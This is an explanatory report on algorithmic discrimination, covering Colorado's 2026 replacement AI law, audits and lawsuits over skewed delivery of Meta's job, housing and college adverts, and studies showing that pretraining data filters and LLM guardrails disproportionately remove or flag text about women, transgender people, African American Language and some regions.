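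Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's AI Act, drops the duties to prevent discrimination, the risk programmes and the annual assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). It relies instead on notice, explanation and human review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's case could delay it.

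| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that AI is in use | Notice that automated technology is in use |
| After a rejection | The main reasons, and how far the system contributed to them | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the technology's role |
| Further information | Types and sources of the data | On request, the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data |
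| Incorrect personal data | Right to correct it | Right to correct it, but not to change a score or prediction |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Duty to look for discrimination | Reasonable care and annual assessments | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new law sets a fairly demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, consider the original evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But a rejected applicant gets this review only on request, and an employer can refuse if the review would not be commercially reasonable. Employers may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they have done so.

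Neither version would let applicants see how other people scored, so the information they received would not reveal a disparity between groups. The 2024 law would at least have required employers to check their systems for discrimination every year. Applicants would have had no right to read those assessments, but the attorney general could have demanded them.

Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The 2026 law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the employer according to what each did, and it voids contracts that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. This would make it harder for either company to avoid liability by blaming the other, although the developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. Applicants would still have to prove discrimination.

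The new law may help such a claim most by letting a Colorado applicant rejected in 2027 find out whether a tool influenced the decision, which version it was and who made it. Workday's attack on the age collective relies on the lack of evidence that its AI scored most of the people in it. The disclosure would identify the practice to challenge, but the applicant would still need data on many other people to show that the practice caused a disparity.

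## Facebook's delivery of job, housing and college adverts

Software can affect who gets a job by determining who sees the advert. On Facebook, the advertiser first chooses who may see the advert, such as all adults in North Carolina (targeting). Facebook then chooses which of those people to show it to (delivery). An employer can target men and women equally and still get an audience that is 90% male.

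The early complaints were about targeting. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica ran housing adverts that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook settled several lawsuits in 2019 by agreeing to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, sex or ZIP code. Its own software still selected which users saw each advert, and Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that this delivery step alone could skew an audience by sex and race. Most of the later audits and legal cases concern delivery.

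### How an auction chooses the audience

Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts that target that user. The advert with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will click, and the quality score rates the advert's text and images. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta, Facebook's owner, bid for them, so Meta's software controls all three numbers.

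Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic and bids $1 per click. Meta's model predicts that 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women will click, and the quality score adds 0.5 cents. The advert is then worth 2.6 cents for a male user and 2.4 cents for a female user. It competes for 1,000 slots shown to men and 1,000 shown to women, against equally strong rivals in both groups.

| Value of the best rival advert | Slots in each group | Men | Women |
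|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 cents | 100 | Wins | Wins |
| Between 2.4 and 2.6 cents | 400 | Wins | Loses |
| Above 2.6 cents | 500 | Loses | Loses |
| Slots won | – | 500 | 100 |

The audience is 83% male, although men were only about a tenth more likely than women to click. If everyone had seen the advert, men would have made up 52.5% of those who clicked. The skew is large because many rival adverts were worth almost the same as the garage's, and an advert worth only slightly more than its rivals wins the whole slot. If only 50 slots in each group had fallen in the middle band, the audience would have been 60% male.

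### Some people cost more to reach

An advert's audience can also become skewed even when men and women are equally likely to click. If other advertisers bid more for women's attention, an advert with a modest bid will lose more of the auctions to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested this explanation after their adverts for careers in science and technology were shown to more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on them.

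Ali and colleagues tested whether budget affects who sees an advert by running the same one with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. A small employer's audience could therefore include a smaller share of women than a large employer's, even with the same advert and targeting.

A bigger budget may correct a skew caused by price, but it does not change Meta's prediction that women are less interested in a particular job. To isolate the effect of the prediction, the researchers ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the adverts themselves.

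### Different adverts, the same target audience

Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an advert, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which include race and address. They uploaded lists of only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from another. Facebook reports delivery by region, so the researchers could infer a viewer's race from the region. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not classify them.

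The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, with five different pictures for each. Adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The results for race are less certain than those for sex, because all the job adverts used the same lists, in which Black and white voters came from different parts of the state. Some of the racial skew could therefore reflect regional differences in demand for particular jobs.

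The researchers ruled out this explanation for the housing adverts by running each advert again with the regions swapped. The Black share of the audience still varied from 51% to over 72%, depending on the property advertised. A neutral advert linking to Google drew an audience at the upper end of that range, so the unusual adverts were those that reached relatively few Black users.

The skew was present from the start, so it can't be explained by Facebook responding to users who had already clicked on or ignored the adverts. The researchers took pictures associated with men or with women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. When the adverts were targeted at all US users, those with "male" pictures still reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those with "female" pictures. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't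 see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

This identifies the cause of the skew but does not show that the predictions were wrong. Perhaps more men than women would have clicked on the lumber adverts. Ali and colleagues also caution that they measured only their own adverts and cannot say how housing and job adverts are delivered in general.

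### Ruling out differences in qualifications

An employer whose job advert reached more men than women could argue that more men are qualified for the job. US law allows employers to target adverts by qualification, but not by sex. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann therefore compared adverts for jobs that needed the same qualifications, at companies with different proportions of men and women in their workforces.

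One pair of adverts sought delivery drivers for Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Most Domino's drivers were men, while Instacart had many more women. If qualifications determined who saw the adverts, both should have reached about the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a larger share of men than the Instacart advert did, in line with the difference between the companies' workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can sell job adverts without it.

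Even with this pairing, women may have been more interested in delivering groceries than pizza, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. But a well-qualified woman who wants to work for Domino's would then miss the advert because of what other women tend to click on.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, published by the same three researchers in 2024, extended the method to education. It paired adverts for public universities with adverts for for-profit colleges, whose students are disproportionately Black. Facebook showed the for-profit adverts to a larger share of Black users. Some for-profit colleges have misled applicants about costs and job prospects, so seeing these adverts may put people at a disadvantage, whereas the disadvantage with job and housing adverts usually comes from not seeing them.

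Global Witness, a campaign group, also ran tests outside the United States, in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that in the Dutch and French tests Global Witness paid to promote real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using neutral pictures and wording, and checked the audience after about a week (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). In Global Witness's British test in 2021, 96% of the people shown an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses were women.

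Unlike the comparison of Domino's and Instacart adverts, these tests compared different occupations, so they don't separate the effect of sex from that of qualifications. They are better evidence that the pattern occurs in many countries than of what causes it.

### The 2022 housing settlement

The US government's case against Meta began with a housing department complaint in 2018 and reached federal court in June 2022. The Department of Justice alleged disparate treatment under the Fair Housing Act, claiming that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and built algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, claiming that the algorithms had unequal effects.

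The two sides settled at once. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054. That was the maximum penalty under the Act at the time, according to the department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta also withdrew a tool that let housing advertisers reach people similar to their existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

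This system compares two distributions. The first describes the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of adverts they saw in that time. The second describes the impressions of the advert itself, counting one each time the advert appears on someone's screen. The gap between the two is

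variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of this advert's impressions|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but women receive 60% of the advert's impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the advert's impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, using four racial categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

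### Estimating race from a name and address

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but doesn't keep a record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two kinds of census statistics. One gives the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and the other shows where each racial group lives. For each race, the method calculates

P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

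and divides the result by the total for all races, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

For example, 50% of people with a user's surname might be white, 40% Black and 10% of other races. The user's area might be home to one in 10,000 white Americans, four in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 10,000 Americans of other races. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 50 : 160 : 10, so the user has a 73% chance of being Black and a 23% chance of being white. Meta assigns people to a group when the probability reaches 50%, so it would count all such users as Black and be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

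These mistakes tend to hide disparities. Suppose the method misclassifies 20% of Black users as white and 10% of white users as Black. If an advert's audience is 52% Black and Black users account for 40% of the eligible impressions, the true variance is 12%. Meta would measure these shares as 46.4% and 38%, a variance of 8.4%, so the advert would appear to meet a 10% limit that it actually exceeds.

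### Noise and bid adjustments

Meta adds random noise to the counts for each group, a technique called differential privacy. If 412 impressions went to Black users, the system might record 405 or 420. This prevents anyone from working out whether a particular person belongs to the group from a small change in the total. An error of eight distorts a count of 40 by a fifth but barely affects a count of 4,000. Imana and colleagues criticise Meta for not publishing how much noise it adds. They also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate of race.

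Once an advert is running, Meta repeatedly uses the noisy counts to measure the advert's variance. A learning algorithm then raises or lowers the bid for the next user by a multiplier. The algorithm receives the latest variance and a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the gap. This can only work if the summary carries information linked to race or sex, so the system reduces the gap by using proxies, which can create disparities in other systems.

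In the garage example, Meta could raise the bid for women by about 10.5%, making the advert worth 2.6 cents for both sexes, and it would win 500 slots in each group. Or Meta could cut the bid for men by about 9.5%, making the advert worth 2.4 cents for both sexes, and it would win only 100 slots in each group. Variance is zero either way. The settlement did not forbid the second option, known as levelling down, in which men get 400 fewer slots and women get no more.

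### The targets and Meta's reported results

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed what share of housing adverts must have a variance of 10% or less, and what share 5% or less. An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed Meta's figures every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Target, adverts with at least 300 impressions | Reported | Target, adverts with over 1,000 impressions | Reported |
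|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data, but it did not run its own adverts or see what advertisers paid. Meta proposed the firm and paid its fees, with the department's consent.

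Imana and colleagues point out that the targets count adverts, whatever their size. The racial target for larger adverts lets 19% of them exceed the 10% limit. In the 32,867 political adverts the researchers examined, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total, a random 19% would account for about 19% of impressions, while the largest 19% accounted for 79%. The researchers do not claim that Meta chose its largest adverts as the exceptions, but the targets would allow it.

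The targets are also based on impressions rather than the number of people who see an advert. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman counts as perfectly balanced.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, one copy with the correction and one without. They switched the correction on by declaring the advert to be about housing. The adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and they spent $20 on each copy. Half the pairs measured delivery by race and half by sex.

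In all 18 pairs of adverts, racial variance was over 10% without the correction and under 10% with it, and 15 of the corrected adverts were under 5%. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected adverts, so there was less to correct.

The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. The researchers could not see the eligible audience's racial makeup, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts, and those adverts will be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, nearly matches the 43% and 57% they calculated from the number of voters on each list who had Facebook accounts.

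On average, the correction also cut the number of people adverts reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of the six tests for the hair product, it levelled down, showing the advert less to both groups being compared. Advertisers could not have known this, because Meta doesn't tell them how the system changes their bids or costs.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but the system appeared to have much less effect there. When the researchers declared the hair advert as a housing advert, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any correction. This comparison used only one advert, repeated on three audiences, and the advert was not for a job, but the results suggest that Meta applied looser limits where it had no legal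 duty to meet the targets.

In the same study, a simpler method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. The researchers split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta could use its own estimates of race to do the same for advertisers. But it would then be openly using race and sex to choose who sees an advert, which is harder to defend legally than adjusting bids without that information.

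Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, instead proposes a setting where users say which adverts for economic opportunities they want to see, so that platforms rely less on their own predictions of relevance. This would help a woman looking for work as a mechanic if she knew about the setting and used it.

### What the system leaves out, and the end of its term

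The Fair Housing Act also covers colour, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the system measures only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. It could therefore show no imbalance even if Facebook rarely showed an advert for flats to disabled people or families with children. The settlement applied only to housing adverts. Meta planned to add insurance and other financial products to its voluntary scheme in early 2025, but neither the settlement nor the scheme covered college adverts.

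The agreement expired on 27 June 2026, the end date given in a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the system is still running. The department's page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists no reviewer's report later than December 2024. Since June 2026 the settlement has not required Meta to meet the targets or pay for a review, so the company could have loosened the system or switched it off without telling anyone. Researchers could check by repeating the paired test.

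The Fair Housing Act still applies, so a new lawsuit is possible. But the federal government seems less likely to bring one based on unequal effects, because it has recently campaigned against disparate-impact liability.

### Five legal outcomes

The bodies that have considered Meta's adverts have very different powers.

| Case | Powers | Outcome | Meta's response | Position in early December 2026 |
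|---|---|---|---|---|
| US housing case, 2022 | Federal court could enforce the settlement | Penalty and new delivery system, with no finding of liability | Denied wrongdoing | Term over, with no known announcement about the system |
| *Liapes v. Facebook*, California Court of Appeal, 2023 | Could reverse the trial court | Claim allowed to continue | Argued that Section 230 protected it | No known ruling on whether it discriminated |
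| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, February 2025 | Issues opinions that are not legally binding | Indirect sex discrimination | Disputed Dutch jurisdiction | Finding stands, with no known change to the algorithm |
| Défenseur des droits, France, October 2025 | Makes recommendations and cannot fine companies | Indirect sex discrimination | Disagreed with the decision | Three-month deadline has passed, with no known change |
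| *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, District of Columbia, July 2025 | Court can award damages and order changes | Claim allowed to continue | Asked the court to dismiss it | No known final ruling |

### Section 230 and the American lawsuits

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provides. If a landlord writes "no children" in a post, the landlord is responsible for those words, and the site generally is not. Meta has argued that the same protection applies to adverts, because advertisers write them and choose their targets.

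Samantha Liapes, a woman in her late forties, sued Facebook under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate intentionally. She alleged that Facebook had kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. The trial court dismissed her case, but the Court of Appeal revived it in September 2023. It accepted that her claim could concern Facebook's own conduct, because she alleged that Facebook had designed tools that sorted users by age and sex, encouraged advertisers to use them, and applied its own algorithm to decide who saw each advert. The court held that, if this was true, Facebook had helped create the unlawful content and Section 230 did not protect it.

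The reasoning depends on the distinction between targeting and delivery. A platform can at least say that it followed instructions when an advertiser excludes women, but it has no discriminatory instruction to follow when the advertiser includes everyone and the platform finds an audience that is 90% male. Ali and colleagues predicted in 2019 that their results might make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers. But *Liapes* binds only trial courts in California, and the appeal judges had to assume that her allegations were true.

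*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* tests delivery more directly. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued in the District of Columbia's local court in February 2025. It alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' adverts towards Black users and public universities' adverts towards white users, much as the 2024 audit found. The suit relies on the District's own human rights and consumer protection laws, so it does not depend on how the federal government interprets federal law. Meta had not promised any correction for college adverts.

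### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness's results led women's rights groups to complain to the equality bodies and data protection authorities in both countries. In Opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025, the Dutch human rights institute found that Facebook had shown adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the institute told it to revise the algorithm.

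Bannor calls this the first time that a European equality body has held a big technology company to account under a national equal treatment law. The complainants had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

France's Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits) reached a similar conclusion about sex on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It gave Meta three months to report how it would make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory. A Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (LexisNexis).

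Both bodies called this indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice with unequal effects. Arguably, it is direct discrimination. Bannor says Meta accepted at the Dutch hearing that its algorithm uses sex, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which adverts. If a woman misses an advert because the software took her sex into account, the practice is hardly neutral. The distinction matters because European law lets a company justify indirect discrimination but, with narrow exceptions, not direct discrimination.

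Under the European test of justification, which also applies in the French benefits case, showing people adverts they are likely to click on would probably count as a legitimate aim. Meta would find it harder to show that its delivery method is necessary, because it built a system for American housing adverts that greatly reduced racial skew while reaching about a tenth fewer people. Meta could reply that reducing sex skew in job adverts is a different task, for which the evidence from that system is much weaker. But the budget-splitting test reduced skew while reaching more people, so Meta would also have to explain why it could not use something similar.

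## Filters that decide which text language models learn from

Developers use software to select the text that language models learn from. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers discard most of what they collect before training begins, and they don't tell the people who wrote it. If a filter discards more text by or about one group, the model has less text from which to learn how that group talks and lives.

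### From web pages to training data

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first audits of such a dataset. It examined C4, which developers had used to train T5 and other large models. C4's makers started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being in English. They also removed every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual.

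| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and a single match removed the whole page.

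### How three filters can reject one harmless sentence

Three common kinds of pretraining filter could remove this invented sentence, each for a different reason: "My lesbian cousin be teaching safe sex at the clinic." The sentence is in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "be teaching" means that she teaches regularly.

A word list matches "sex" regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it treats a health class like pornography. C4's rule would remove a clinic's whole page, including its opening hours, for containing the word.

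**A toxicity classifier** scores text, and the developer removes anything that scores above a threshold. The classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. If "lesbian" appeared mostly in insults in those comments, the word raises the score of other text that contains it. Annotators may also have labelled African American Language as offensive more readily than other English.

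**A quality classifier** learns to tell a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. A short personal remark in dialect doesn't resemble an encyclopedia, so it scores low. Developers may then keep only the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of pages, so even good pages can be discarded.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended.

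### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American Language and text about LGBTQ people. Much of the text about LGBTQ people was not pornographic. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), this audit shows that such lists suppress writing by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of identities and body parts.

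Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find texts in African American Language in twelve training datasets. The classifier identified 447,032 in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it. The list therefore removed an estimated 37% of these texts, compared with 8% of all pages.

The classifier made many mistakes, though. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts the classifier was least confident about, and in 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of rappers, so the 37% figure includes a lot of text with little value.

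The list removed some text that the speakers thought a model should not imitate. But they still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to write, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, though they rarely agreed with each other about stereotypes. Some of these texts contained listed words disguised with asterisks or altered spelling. The speakers thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts.

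### African American Language in newer datasets

In most of the twelve datasets, about 0.1% of texts or fewer were in African American Language, even by the classifier's generous count. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language. The comparison did not apply a threshold, so it does not show what share of each set of texts a developer would discard. The texts in African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the gap if a filter favours long documents.

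Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia do not always score the dialect lower. Most filters also scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics and tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Filters for harm and filters for quality

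Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. Many recent ones, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harmful text, and others described it only vaguely. The researchers therefore rebuilt seven known filters and ran them on web pages from August 2024 that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Their study uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

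| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because of the kinds of pages women appeared on. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was "pornographic actor". Other matches were clearly mistakes. One of the most common matches on the slur list was "married to", and the most common on C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name.

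The quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. If a developer used both C4's list and the OpenWebText filter, and the two acted independently, about 54% of mentions of Western men and 64% of mentions of Western women would remain. A developer who looked only at the harm filters would misjudge which sex loses more text overall.

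A quality filter is also a poor substitute for a harm filter. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged as harmful.

Quality filters may also affect how well models learn queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences covering more than 500 slang terms, such as "throw shade". One toxicity classifier wrongly flagged 7.8% of the sentences, and another flagged 31.2%. A model trained on Dolma, an open dataset, was worse at predicting text containing terms that had low quality scores, but its performance had no significant link with the terms' toxicity scores.

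This correlation has another possible explanation. A rare slang term is hard to predict because the model was trained on few examples of it, and sentences containing it may get low quality scores because they are informal. The model might have predicted the same terms poorly even if nobody had filtered the data.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Filters can remove text about a group before training, and guardrails can then block similar text when people use the model. Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters and three guardrails on web sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. HateBERT is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. The table gives the share of sentences each one flagged.

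| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
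| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The audit's figures for the other three filters don't support its conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. The slur list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people.

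These rates are much higher than those for ordinary web text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test on pages from the same crawl, the same word list removed at most 4.2% of mentions of any group. According to the 2026 audit, its rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and this selection alone can create a gap.

Suppose the web contains 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people, and the word list flags 100 of each. The other filters flag another 30 sentences about transgender people and 106 about cisgender people. The word list then accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people (100 of 130) and 49% of those about cisgender people (100 of 206). These shares almost exactly match the published rates, even though the list flags 1% of the sentences about each group.

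It is also unclear which sentences the published rates cover. For sentences with cisgender mentions, the four filters' rates add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% must have gone unflagged.

The guardrails' results are not fully independent evidence, because the guardrails tended to classify sentences the same way the word list did. If the sampled sentences about transgender people contained more sexual vocabulary, all four systems would flag them more often. The audit does not separate the effect of the identity from the effect of the surrounding words. Researchers could separate the two by swapping "transgender" for "cisgender" in the same sentences, as the hiring experiments did with names.

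Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged one sentence that described how doctors examine warts. Other sentences expressed political opinions that the students thought a model should know about.

The two students agreed with each other 85% of the time, but they cannot represent the range of views on what is harmful. They recommended keeping an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might make sex workers less visible, a recommendation many developers would dispute. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of how much of all filtered text is harmless.

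### Why the Central American rates were so high

C4's word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, so almost all of these sentences must have contained a listed term. Most listed terms are sexual. Ethnic slurs are an unlikely explanation, since the slur list flagged only 0.2% of the same sentences.

Most of the Central American sentences with sexual terms probably came from pornography or adverts for sexual services, rather than from text that uses such terms incidentally, such as a leaflet on safe sex. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which classify whole sentences, flagged 95.9% and 98.7% of them. For transgender mentions, Llama Guard flagged only half as many sentences as the word list did.

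The audit cannot confirm this because it gives neither the source pages nor the number of sentences for each region. A rate of 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences, but they could all have come from a few websites that repeat the same text. Counting the websites would help show whether they did. Another test would be to run the guardrails on the same sentences with "Guatemalan" changed to "Danish". If the results stayed the same, they would reflect the pages in the sample rather than how guardrails treat Central Americans, and filtering out those pages would not affect a Honduran newspaper.

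Some other regional groups were small. The percentages for Eastern Europe are consistent with a group of just 63 sentences, which would give the word list's 76.2% rate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Filtering pictures by their captions

Developers of image models use a different kind of quality filter. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. A photograph of a dog captioned "dog on a beach" scores high, and one captioned "IMG_2041" scores low. To build DataComp, an academic dataset, researchers started with 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

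*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) compared the sets of picture-caption pairs before and after CLIP filtered them. CLIP was more likely to exclude pairs related to LGBTQ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. The researchers inferred these characteristics from the pictures, captions and websites, so some of the labels will be wrong.

They also found that the filter removed a larger share of pairs from some already scarce groups than from common ones. If a group makes up 2% of the original pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of its pairs but 30% of all pairs, the group's share falls to 2% × 20 ÷ 30, or about 1.3%.

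CLIP itself learned from web pictures and captions, and earlier research had found that it associates white people more strongly with being American. A filter based on CLIP can pass such associations on to new models. Developers used it anyway because models trained on the filtered pairs did better on standard tests of image classification, which don't measure whether a model can produce a convincing picture of an older woman.

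### The case for filtering, and what it does to models

Unfiltered web data contains pornography, abuse and illegal material. In 2023 a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset already filtered with CLIP, and its distributors withdrew it. Filtering too little can also harm the groups that filters disadvantage. If most pages containing "lesbian" are pornographic and the developer keeps them all, the model may learn to associate lesbians with pornography.

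There is some evidence that filtering changes how models behave. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which removing toxic text reduced unsafe outputs but lowered scores on standard tests. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same research found that models trained on the filtered text were worse at recognising toxic language. A developer who wants a model to moderate abuse may therefore need to include some abusive text in its training data.

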